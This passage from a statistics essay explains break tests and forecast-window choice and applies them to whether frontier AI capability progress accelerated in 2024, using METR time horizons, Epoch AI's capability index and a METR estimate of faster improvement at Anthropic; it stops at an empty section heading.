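A second version of the test uses the ordinary residuals from one fit to the whole sample. Their running total always ends at zero, and if the mean shifts once, the total tends to be furthest from zero at the break. In simulations cited by Stata, the recursive version was better at detecting early breaks and the ordinary version was better at detecting late ones.

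The recursive version is particularly weak at detecting recent changes. Suppose the mean shifts for the last 10 of 100 observations. On average, the total will reach the line by the end only if the shift is at least about three times the standard deviation of the noise. A shift about a third of that size would be enough for the largest F statistic with 10% trimming.

The recursive version works for a trend line. Dufour (1982) explains that if the coefficients are stable, recursive residuals have a mean of zero and constant variance and are uncorrelated with each other. This is true even when the explanatory variable is the date, so the same boundary lines apply, whereas Andrews's thresholds for the largest F don't apply to a slope on time. But the noise must be independent. Autocorrelated errors can keep the same sign for long stretches without any break, so the test rejects stability too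 often.

### Using some data from before the break

Pesaran and Timmermann showed that even an analyst who knows the date of a break may forecast better by keeping some data from before it.

Suppose a country's average growth rate changed by δ = 1 percentage point eight years ago, and yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ = 2 points. An analyst estimates the current average from the v₂ = 8 years since the break and the last v₁ years before it. The pre-break years add a squared bias of (v₁/(v₁ + v₂))²δ² but reduce the variance to σ²/(v₁ + v₂). The mean squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance.

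| Years included from before the break | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.78 |

Including three earlier years works best, and including eight removes the advantage. The first few earlier years help because the squared bias starts near zero and grows slowly, while the variance falls fastest at first.

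If λ is the share of the window that lies before the break, the mean squared error is λ²δ² + (1 − λ)σ²/v₂. This is smallest when

λ = σ²/(2v₂δ²).

In the example, λ is 4/(2 × 8 × 1) = 0.25, so the best window includes about 2.7 earlier years. If the change were half a point, λ would be 1, and the analyst should use all the old data. If the change were 2 points, the best window would include one earlier year.

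The best window also depends on the noise level before the break. If the standard deviation was 1 before the break and 2 after it, the best window includes four pre-break years, which lower the mean squared error from 0.50 to 0.36. If the standard deviation was 4 before the break and still 2 after it, adding even one pre-break year raises the error from 0.50 to 0.60.

Forecasts improve only slightly in this example. The expected squared forecast error falls from 4.50 to 4.44, because next year's growth has its own noise, with a variance of 4, which no choice of window can reduce.

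This gain is also hard to achieve in practice because the best share depends on the size of the break. Here, the estimated change in growth has a standard error of at least 0.7 points, so estimates of 0.3 and 1.7 would both be unsurprising. The formula would include all the old data if the estimate were 0.3, but only about one year of it if the estimate were 1.7. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, the method that estimates the best share often did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break. For a small change in one coefficient halfway through 100 observations, its mean squared forecast error was 0.868 times that of the full sample, against 0.862 for the post-break data. Even with the true break date supplied, the figures were 0.808 and 0.803.

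They also tried *cross-validation*, which sets aside the last quarter of the sample, forecasts it from windows with different start dates, and picks the start date with the smallest errors. This often worked well, but not when the break was close to the period set aside. With a large break after observation 75 of 100, the relative error was 0.56, compared with 0.40 for post-break data alone. Each window had to include at least ten observations before the test period, so every window contained data from before the break. *Rolling Window Selection for Out-Of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2017) proposes choosing the length of a rolling window by minimizing the forecaster's expected squared loss, and applies this method to US output growth and inflation.

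A window that is good for forecasting can be bad for measuring a change. When the window includes three years from before the break, the estimated growth rate in the example is on average 27% of the way from the new rate back to the old one. That may be a sensible compromise for a forecast, but as a measure of growth since the break, it would understate an acceleration.

### Averaging over windows

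A forecaster can average forecasts from windows of many lengths instead of choosing one window. This gives old observations less weight without dropping them, because recent observations are in every window and old ones are only in the longest.

In the growth example, suppose the record has eight years before the break and eight after. A forecaster who doesn't know the break date averages the estimates from the last 4 years, the last 5, and so on up to all 16. Each of the four latest years gets a weight of 12%, and the earliest year gets 0.5%. This average has a mean squared error of 0.40, lower than the 0.44 for the best single window, even though choosing that window requires knowing the break's date and size.

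For a large break, the average is less accurate than the post-break estimate because many of the windows include data from before the break. If growth had changed by 3 points instead of 1, the mean squared error would be 0.75 for the average and still 0.50 for the post-break estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations had the same pattern. For a small change halfway through the sample, the relative forecast error was 0.825 when averaging over windows and 0.862 when using only data after the estimated break. For a large change, it was 0.546 with averaging and 0.487 with post-break data.

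A forecaster can also down-weight old data directly. With *exponential weights*, each observation gets a fixed fraction of the weight of the next one. In the growth example with a long record before the break, a fraction of 0.9 gives a mean squared error of 0.40, about the same as window averaging. A fraction of 0.8 gives 0.47, because the estimate relies on too few observations, and 0.95 gives 0.54, because too much of the old growth rate remains. The forecaster no longer has to choose a start date, but the choice of fraction matters in much the same way.

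### Averaging over plausible break dates

Averaging over all windows ignores any evidence about when the break occurred. Altansukh and Osborn (2021), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, propose using only the dates in a confidence set for the break. They fit the model to the data after each date, make a forecast from each fit, and average the forecasts. Every forecast uses the observations after the last date in the set, some also use observations between the first and last dates, and none uses earlier observations.

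A large break usually has a narrow confidence set for its date, so the forecast is close to one from post-break data alone. The set is wider when the break is small, which makes the method more like averaging over all windows. If a test finds no break, the forecast uses the full sample.

They tested the method on 5,000 simulated series of 100 observations for each type of break. The breaks came halfway through, and the forecasting model included the previous value of the series and one other variable. The table gives the mean squared forecast error relative to using the full sample, so a value below 1 means the method forecast better than ignoring the break.

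| What changed | Data after the estimated break | Average over the confidence set | Average over all windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.124 | 1.029 | 1.039 |
| Small shift in the mean | 1.008 | 0.964 | 0.927 |
| Large shift in the mean | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.720 |
| Large shift, noise four times as large afterwards | 1.200 | 1.013 | 1.009 |
| Large shift, noise half as large afterwards | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.430 |

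The average over the confidence set is never far from the best of the three. For the small shift, using only the data after the estimated break is slightly worse than ignoring the break. Averaging over all windows is best in that case, but it does much worse when the break is large and the later data are less noisy.

These results depend on the type of confidence set. The set in the table, developed by Eo and Morley, contains the dates that a likelihood ratio test doesn't reject. Altansukh and Osborn also tried Bai's interval, but it was often too short and gave less accurate forecasts in almost every case.

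The 12% loss when nothing changed comes partly from false alarms. The break test allowed for unequal noise but still found a break in 18% of these series, instead of the intended 5%. Altansukh and Osborn reduced this to 8% by first testing for a change in the size of the noise, then rescaling the data to make the noise even and repeating the test for a break in the coefficients. The loss from using only data after the estimated break then fell to about 5%.

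They also applied the two-step procedure to quarterly growth in US output per hour. Starting with data up to the end of 2013, they forecast one quarter ahead, added the actual figure, and repeated this until the end of 2018. The table again gives forecast errors relative to those from the full sample.

| Sector | Data after the estimated break | Average over the confidence set | Average over all windows |
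|---|---|---|---|
| Non-farm business | 1.017 | 1.000 | 1.021 |
| Manufacturing | 0.864 | 0.775 | 0.830 |
| Durable goods manufacturing | 0.797 | 0.755 | 0.758 |

Using all the data to 2018, they found no break in average growth for non-farm business. In manufacturing, they estimated a break in the second quarter of 2010, when average growth fell from 3.6% to 0.2% a year. The confidence set for the date contained 25 quarters, so the timing was quite uncertain. In durable goods, average growth fell from 4.1% to 0.5% a year, and the set contained 41 quarters.

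Compared with using the full sample, averaging over the confidence set reduced the squared error by about 25% in both manufacturing series, and both reductions were statistically significant at the 5% level. But each comparison uses only 20 forecasts, and the difference between 0.755 and 0.758 is negligible. The advantage over the full sample was also smaller when the evaluation covered the last 30 quarters instead, because the earliest forecasts then had little data from after the break.

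### Testing over many window sizes

A forecaster who compares two models with rolling estimates has to choose a window length, and the choice can determine which model seems better. Studies of exchange rates have used monthly windows ranging from 93 to 216 observations. Rossi and Inoue developed tests that allow for a search over this choice:

1. For each window length, make forecasts with both models and calculate the average difference in their losses, such as their squared errors.
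2. Divide the difference by its standard error.
3. Take either the largest absolute value over all window lengths or the average absolute value.
4. Compare it with a threshold that allows for the search.

If the window lengths range from 15% to 85% of the sample and neither model is a special case of the other, the 5% threshold is 2.75 for the largest value and 1.74 for the average, compared with the usual 1.96 for a single window. A significant result means that the models' accuracy differs for at least some window lengths, but it doesn't show which length is best.

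Their simulations show why the higher threshold is necessary. For three kinds of forecast test on 200 observations, they searched every window length from 30 to 170 and kept the most significant result without adjusting the threshold. This produced false findings in 17.5% to 25.3% of the simulations, instead of 5%. When they tried only five window lengths, the rate was still above 13%, and a larger sample doesn't solve the problem.

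Testing a single window can instead miss a real difference, especially when one model is better for only part of the period. Rossi and Inoue used monthly exchange rates from 1973 to 2008 to compare a model based on interest-rate differences between countries with a random walk, which predicts no change. With a window of 120 months, the interest-rate model was significantly better at the 5% level only for Canada and Italy. Tests covering many window lengths found more evidence in its favour, even with their stricter thresholds. The model tended to do best with short windows, which Rossi and Inoue take as a sign that the relationship between interest rates and exchange rates changed over time.

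## Did AI capability progress speed up in 2024?

On most measures that go back far enough, the best AI models improved faster from 2024 on than in the few years before. The size and starting month of the speedup are much less certain, as is whether progress jumped once or stayed faster. Most of the evidence comes from two series, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each has fewer than twenty points on its trend line, and the points are unevenly spaced.

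### METR's doubling time by start date

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the model on every task, and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's chance of success against the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR then fits a trend line to the logarithms of these horizons, using only models that set a new record when they came out.

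The table gives METR's doubling times for both versions of its task set, with confidence intervals in brackets where METR published them.

| Start of window | Old tasks: doubling time, days | Record-setting models | New tasks: doubling time, days | Record-setting models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 17 | 196 | 14 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 14 | 131 (107–161) | 11 |
| 2024 | 109 | about 12 | 89 | about 9 |

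METR counts 17 record-setting models on the old tasks and 11 on the new ones. The other counts come from adding or subtracting the models released before each start date. On the new tasks, the window from 2019 uses the old scores of three early models. The choice of start date affects the doubling time more than the change of tasks does. On the old tasks, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by 44%, while switching to the new tasks cuts the doubling time from 2024 by 18%.

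The confidence intervals leave out much of the uncertainty. METR computes them by resampling the tasks and the runs, so they reflect how much the doubling time might change with different tasks, but not with a different handful of models or a different start date.

Epoch AI has published a copy of METR's old scores, so we can try other start dates. The next table shows a reverse recursive estimate, in which every window ends in November 2025.

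| First model in the window | Release | Models | Doubling time, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 17 | 196 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 14 | 166 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 13 | 145 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12 | 132 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 11 | 140 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 10 | 136 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 7 | 150 |

As the start of the window moves later, the estimated doubling time falls until the start reaches spring 2024, and then stops falling. A single lasting speed-up at about that time would produce this pattern. The estimate in the last row is very imprecise, with a 95% range from about 100 to 275 days, so we can't rule out another change in 2025 from these scores.

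The first two rows match METR's figures almost exactly, but no row comes near the 109 days that METR gives for a window from 2024. A straight line through the record-setting models from 2024 gives 132 days. METR presumably selected or weighted the models differently for its estimate, so that estimate is weak evidence that the pace of progress has nearly doubled.

The earliest points also strongly affect the estimated trend because they are so far from the rest. METR estimates GPT-2's time horizon at 0.04 minutes, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.13. If the true value were 0.13, the doubling time from 2019 would be 213 days instead of 196.

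Estimates from shorter windows varied with when they were made. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, which was less than he had thought possible at the start of the year. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is between METR's January figures for windows starting in 2023 and in 2024, so by itself it isn't evidence of a further speed-up.

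### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so models that never took the same tests can be compared. Epoch AI looked for a break in its trend, starting with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and keeping only the 17 that set a new record. It tried 5,000 break dates in the middle 80% of the period, fitted two lines joined at each date, and chose the date with the smallest squared error.

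The best date for the break was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before it and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

Epoch AI compared the broken line with a straight one using the BIC and the AIC, a similar criterion that penalises extra parameters less. Lower scores are better on both, and the broken line scored 47.0 against 50.4 on the BIC and 43.6 against 48.8 on the AIC. Epoch AI counted the break date as a parameter, which partly allows for the search for the best date. The AIC figures imply that the break removes about 42% of the squared error that a straight line leaves, and that the change in slope is about 3.2 times its standard error.

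Beaulieu and colleagues needed a ratio of 3.1 to call a break in the global temperature series significant when they had searched for its date. The ECI result would just pass that threshold. But a series of 17 points needs a higher threshold than half a century of annual temperatures, so the evidence from the index alone is borderline.

Epoch AI also resampled its models 2,000 times and refitted the lines. The broken line had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. The 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the break date was March 2023 to August 2024, so both the size of the speed-up and its start date are quite uncertain.

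Two joined lines also assume that progress was steady on each side of the break. The record-setters' own scores give a different impression:

| Period | First and last record-setter | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 – March 2023 | Gopher (104.0) to GPT-4 (125.8) | 17 |
| March 2023 – April 2024 | GPT-4 (125.8) to GPT-4 Turbo (127.3) | 1.4 |
| April – December 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (127.3) to o1 (142.3) | 22 |
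| December 2024 – November 2025 | o1 (142.3) to Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | 13 |

The rate of 8 points a year before the break averages a fast rise and a year in which the record hardly moved. The rate of 15 points a year after the break averages a burst in 2024 and a slower 2025. Starting the series in March 2023 instead of December 2021 would leave only the slow year to compare with recent progress, so the estimated speed-up would be much larger. Epoch AI says that its conclusions don't change substantially without the models from before 2023. Dropping those models may not change whether progress accelerated, but it is hard to see how the estimated speed-up could stay about the same size.

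These four rates exaggerate the contrasts, because each depends on only two scores and the dividing dates were chosen after looking at the data. The early scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's interval for the first GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, and OpenAI's June 2023 update of the same model scores only 121.9. If the first version had also scored 121.9, the index would have risen by 5 points a year over the slow period instead of 1.4.

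Such errors persist in a frontier series. When a model sets the record with a score inflated by luck, later models that are better don't appear in the series until one of them beats that score. The series then shows a stall followed by a catch-up, even if progress was smooth.

### Why the break date is so hard to pin down

Epoch AI applied the same method to METR's time horizons and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. One analyst instead dropped a random fifth of METR's record-setting models a few thousand times, and each time refitted a trend line with a break. The median break date was in late April 2024. Half of the dates fell between late February and early May, and 90% fell between the start of 2023 and about 11 May 2024.

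These resampled dates are for METR's series, for which Epoch AI found an October date. They match Epoch AI's April date for the ECI but are not a check on it.

The difference seems to come largely from the release dates the analysts gave a few models. Epoch AI's copy of METR's scores dates GPT-4o to November 2024, when OpenAI released a later version, and GPT-3.5 to September 2023. With those dates, neither model sets a record. Fitting two joined lines to the 15 models that do gives a break in October 2024, with the horizon growing 1.4 times as fast afterwards, as Epoch AI reported.

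Dating the two models to their first releases, in May 2024 and March 2022, makes both record-setters and moves the best break date five months earlier, to May 2024, even though the scores are unchanged. Dating GPT-2 to its first announcement in February 2019, instead of its full release that November, leaves the break in May but raises the speed-up from about 1.5 to 1.7 times.

GPT-4o has this much influence because its horizon was only slightly longer than the previous record, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet doubled it five weeks later. The best-fitting bend is therefore at GPT-4o. The resampled dates cluster just before its release, which suggests that their narrow range mostly reflects the position of one model. Resampling by dropping a fifth of the data also understates the uncertainty. For an ordinary average, it produces only half as much variation as drawing a new sample would.

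The break date matters because people use it to look for a cause. The leading candidate is the arrival of *reasoning models*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, so reasoning models came too late to have caused the break if it happened in April.

But the April date comes from a model in which the two lines must join. Suppose the index, measured without noise at evenly spaced points, rose at a constant rate from December 2021 to December 2025, except for a single jump in September 2024. The best-fitting pair of joined lines would bend in early 2024, more than seven months before the jump, because the fit has to start climbing early to reach the higher scores that follow. So an estimated break in April is compatible with a jump in September.

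Some of the improvement came before September. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 on the ECI in May 2024, 4 points above the previous record, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet doubled the time-horizon record in June. Neither was a reasoning model. Reasoning models may well be the main cause of the speed-up, but probably not the only one.

### Eight curves instead of one break

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) revisited the question with a better design. The first study had compared the broken line only with a straight one, so it couldn't distinguish a break from a gradual speed-up.

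The new study fitted eight curves to each of four measures: a straight line, a line that could bend once, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and five curves that bent upwards by different amounts. Those five ranged from a gentle logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data, using an expanding window:

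1. Fit each curve to the data up to an early cutoff, with at least four or five points.
2. Predict the scores in the following six months and calculate the typical error.
3. Add one observation to the data and repeat.
4. Average the errors and rank the curves.
5. Drop single observations, or blocks of them, and see whether another curve takes first place. If a curve does so in at least 5% of these trials, count it among the best.

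| Measure | First cutoff | Did progress accelerate? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR time horizon, in logarithms | January 2024 | Yes |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | No |

For the first three measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. These differences are a level shift and a slope change, but they divide the models by type instead of by date, so a non-reasoning model released in 2025 still belongs to the slower line.

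Several of the upward curves predicted almost as well. The models fit the past similarly, but their forecasts differ widely, since two straight lines imply steady progress from here on and a hyperbola implies explosive growth. Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. That conclusion seems right, and more useful than the first study's single ratio of 1.85.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a constant doubling time fits much better than a hyperbolic curve. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's result, because METR's comparison covered a much longer period, from 2019 to March 2025, with only six months of reasoning models. Epoch AI used data from about 2023 on, which included a year and a half of them.

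The study also dealt with two weaknesses of frontier series. One is that models come out at irregular intervals. METR's scores include no record-setting model between May 2020 and March 2022 but four between August and November 2025, and least squares weights each model equally. Epoch AI therefore also filled in a value for every day between releases, so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

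The other weakness is that the analysis includes only record-setting models. Epoch AI also repeated it with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The broad conclusions were the same each time, which is good evidence that neither weakness created the acceleration.

Three of the four measures show a speed-up, but they are not independent confirmations because they score many of the same models and all lean towards programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers automatically.

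WeirdML V2, the exception, also tests programming, but a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break. If training explains the exception, progress sped up on the kinds of work that developers trained models for, and it may have sped up little or not at all in fields where answers are harder to check.

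### Does the speed-up depend on the scale?

A claim that progress accelerated assumes that equal steps on the scale mean equal amounts of progress. That assumption is fairly safe for economic output or temperature. For AI capability, the data mainly show which model is better, while the size of the gap depends on the scale the analyst builds. Stretching the upper part of the scale can turn a steady trend into an accelerating one without changing the models' ranking.

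METR's scale counts every doubling of task length as the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He fitted a flexible curve to the relationship between a task's difficulty for an AI and the logarithm of human time, rather than assuming a straight line. The curve was close to straight in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is not much harder for an AI than a 2-minute one.

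Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases on METR's scale. On METR's new tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025. So for most of 2023 and 2024, the record horizon was in the easier range.

On a scale of difficulty, progress in those two years was smaller than the time horizons suggest, and progress since then has been larger by comparison. This would make the speed-up sharper and probably later than on METR's scale. It would also fit the ECI's slow year after GPT-4. The objection to the scale is serious for anyone extrapolating a doubling time, but the acceleration remains even if the objection is right.

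Errors in the human times may also be a problem, because METR averages the times of the people who completed a task and treats that average as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) allows for failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks that no human completed.

The horizons are rather uncertain. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down on a log scale without changing its slope.

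ErnestScribbler shows that the horizon's doubling time is fairly well measured, which is compatible with Fithian's finding that a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises but couldn't test. Suppose the best model's measured horizon rises from 5 minutes to 320, which is six doublings, but the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones. For people of equal skill, the last horizon would be 640 minutes. That makes seven doublings in the same time, so the true doubling time would be a seventh shorter.

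METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, so an error of this kind would be hardest to notice in the longest tasks. It also warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These limitations matter little for 2024, when the best horizons were under an hour, but a great deal for the most recent models.

### Did the whole field speed up, or the laboratory in the lead?

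A frontier series can accelerate even if every laboratory improves at a constant rate. Suppose one laboratory's best model scores 100 and gains 8 points a year, while another's scores 90 and gains 13. The second overtakes the first after two years, and the slope of the frontier then rises from 8 to 13. Because the highest of several straight lines can only bend upwards, a frontier series is biased towards showing acceleration.

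nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, made a related argument in November 2026. The frontier of the ECI did become about twice as steep in 2024, but this was really a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models then set most of the records. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their own trend became about twice as steep only in late 2025. It had been a little steeper than OpenAI's to begin with, so Anthropic then caught up and took over the frontier.

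Epoch AI's scores to December 2025 support the first half of this. OpenAI made 10 of the 17 record-setting models, including 8 of the 11 after the estimated break. Google DeepMind made the other three. Anthropic set its only record in February 2024. The table compares the two companies before and after mid-2024, using the first and last model in each period.

| Company | Period | Models | Points a year |
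|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 – May 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 – December 2025 | GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 | 15.0 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 – June 2024 | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 – November 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.9 |

Anthropic's rate of improvement hardly changed, while OpenAI's rose from almost zero to slightly above Anthropic's. OpenAI's earlier rate depends on the same doubtful GPT-4 score as before, so the sevenfold increase is not a reliable estimate. But that score alone can't explain the contrast between the companies. With GPT-4 at 121.9, OpenAI's earlier rate would be 5.6 points a year.

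OpenAI's scores also look more like a one-time jump than a lasting increase in pace. They rose by 13 points between August and December 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, and by 10 points over the next year. If that pattern is real, extrapolating the frontier's 15 points a year would treat a one-time gain as part of the continuing trend.

The argument matters most for interpreting Anthropic's later speed-up. The post responds to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which notes a break in the company's trend. Many people attribute that break to coding agents that help develop new models, a process that could reinforce itself. But nostalgebraist points out that if the field had sped up twice, the frontier should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. The simplest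 reading is that both got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic got it later.

The timing doesn't fit this account well. Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.5 points more than the company's best model of four months earlier. If reasoning itself produced the faster trend, Anthropic's trend should have changed then, not at the end of the year. The account therefore holds only if the scale of reasoning training mattered more than its first use, which the ECI scores can't test. Splitting the frontier by company also leaves even fewer points for each trend line. Anthropic has only nine models that set a company record from July 2023 to November 2025, and its late-2025 break would begin with the last one or two.

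## Can a break in the last few observations be trusted?

A break in the last few observations usually can't be trusted by itself. People most want to know about a speed-up while it is happening, when few observations have followed it. But the break tests described earlier exclude dates near the end of the sample. With the usual 15% trimming, a search through a four-year record can't find a break in the last seven months. An analyst who doesn't want to wait for more data needs a different kind of test.

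### Comparing the latest observations with earlier ones

Donald Andrews published such a test in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (2003). It works with very few observations after the suspected break, even a single one. For a series with a constant mean, the steps are roughly these:

1. Name the suspected break date, with n observations before it and m after it.
2. Estimate the mean, and calculate how far the average of the last m observations is from it.
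3. Do the same for every run of m consecutive observations before the break. There are n − m + 1 of these runs.
4. Count the earlier runs that are at least as far from the mean as the latest one. Their share of all the earlier runs is the p-value.

(For each earlier run, Andrews also re-estimates the mean without half of that run's observations, which corrects for short samples.)

This method would have worked quickly on the Nile record. Suppose an analyst at the end of 1901 suspected that the flow had dropped after 1898. Only three readings had followed, 774, 840 and 874, and their average was 268 below the earlier mean of 1,098. The 28 earlier years contain 26 runs of three, and the most extreme of them, 1878–1880, averaged only 149 above the mean. If nothing had changed, the chance that the latest run would be the most extreme of the 27 would have been about 1 in 27.

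The noise can be non-normal or autocorrelated as long as it behaves the same way throughout the series, because the earlier runs then have the same autocorrelation as the latest one. If the series has a unit root, the analyst should apply the test to its period-to-period changes.

A longer history before the break adds little power to detect it. With three independent observations after the break, the mean has to shift by about 1.6 standard deviations of the noise for a test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting it, however many observations came before. The Nile's drop was 1.9 standard deviations.

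The length of the history limits how small the p-value can be. Reaching the 5% level takes at least 19 earlier runs, so if three observations follow the break, at least 21 must come before it. Few AI series are that long. As with Chow's test, the analyst also needs a reason for choosing the break date that doesn't come from the data. Someone who tests the latest three readings every year will get a false alarm about one year in twenty.

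### How soon could anyone detect an acceleration?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI. The method gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises with the model's capability along an S-shaped curve, reaching 50% when capability equals difficulty.

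Ho and colleagues simulated models whose capability rose by 0.55 units a year, the rate they had measured for real frontier models, until a set date when the rate doubled. Benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old rate. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, fitted two lines to the frontier models, and estimated the break date from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one was large enough.

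With moderate noise and every model accelerating, the alarm went off two to three months after the doubling. But it also went off in an average of 38% of the series that had no acceleration, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues describe the method as ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations, not for confirming them.

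A false-alarm rate of 38% makes an alarm weak evidence. Suppose there was a 25% chance beforehand that the pace of progress had doubled, and that a real doubling sets off the alarm 90% of the time. Then only 44% of alarms would be real. The main problem is probably that the rule uses the ratio of the two slopes without accounting for their uncertainty. A slope fitted to three months of data can easily be twice the true one by chance.

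A formula for the uncertainty helps to explain the waiting time. Suppose the slope before the break is well known, the two lines meet at a known date, and r models a year come out afterwards, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. After T years, the standard error of the change in slope is approximately

σ√(3/(rT³)).

Waiting twice as long makes the estimate 2.8 times as precise, while doubling the number of models per year makes it only 1.4 times as precise. The formula implies that the waiting time for a given precision is proportional to σ^(2/3), so eight times the noise should require waiting four times as long. In the experiment, raising the noise eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long.

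The formula implies that a larger acceleration should be detected much sooner, but Ho and colleagues were surprised to find that size made little difference. Their simulation also included many models, 600 over ten years in the paper's example, whereas the two most discussed breaks of 2026 each come from a single company with far fewer.

### Anthropic's scores since October 2025

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Their main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

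The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The choice of analysis matters at least as much as the noise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Lorica also notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

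A ratio of slopes depends on the base period as much as on recent progress. The faster trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. The table divides 29 points by METR's base rate and by others that an analyst might have used. The others come from the ECI scores in the previous section, and a point on the ECI may not be exactly as large as a point on the AECI.

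| Base period | Points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frontier, before April 2024 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| Anthropic, July 2023 – June 2024 | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic, June 2024 – November 2025 | 13.9 | 2.1 |
| METR's base, March 2024 – October 2025 | about 15 | 1.9 |
| Whole frontier, after April 2024 | 15.5 | 1.9 |

METR clearly didn't pick its base to exaggerate the acceleration, since most alternatives would give a larger ratio. But a smaller problem with its start date is that the base may open with an unusually high score, as a temperature trend does when it starts in 1998. An Anthropic model set an ECI record in early 2024, and luck tends to inflate record scores. If the base contained eight evenly spaced scores and the first were 3 points too high, correcting it would raise the base rate by about 1 point a year and lower the ratio to about 1.8.

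METR itself lists an unusually slow base period among the reasons the true acceleration could be smaller. It offers two possible explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the speed-up is measurement error, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

### A jump, a faster pace, or both

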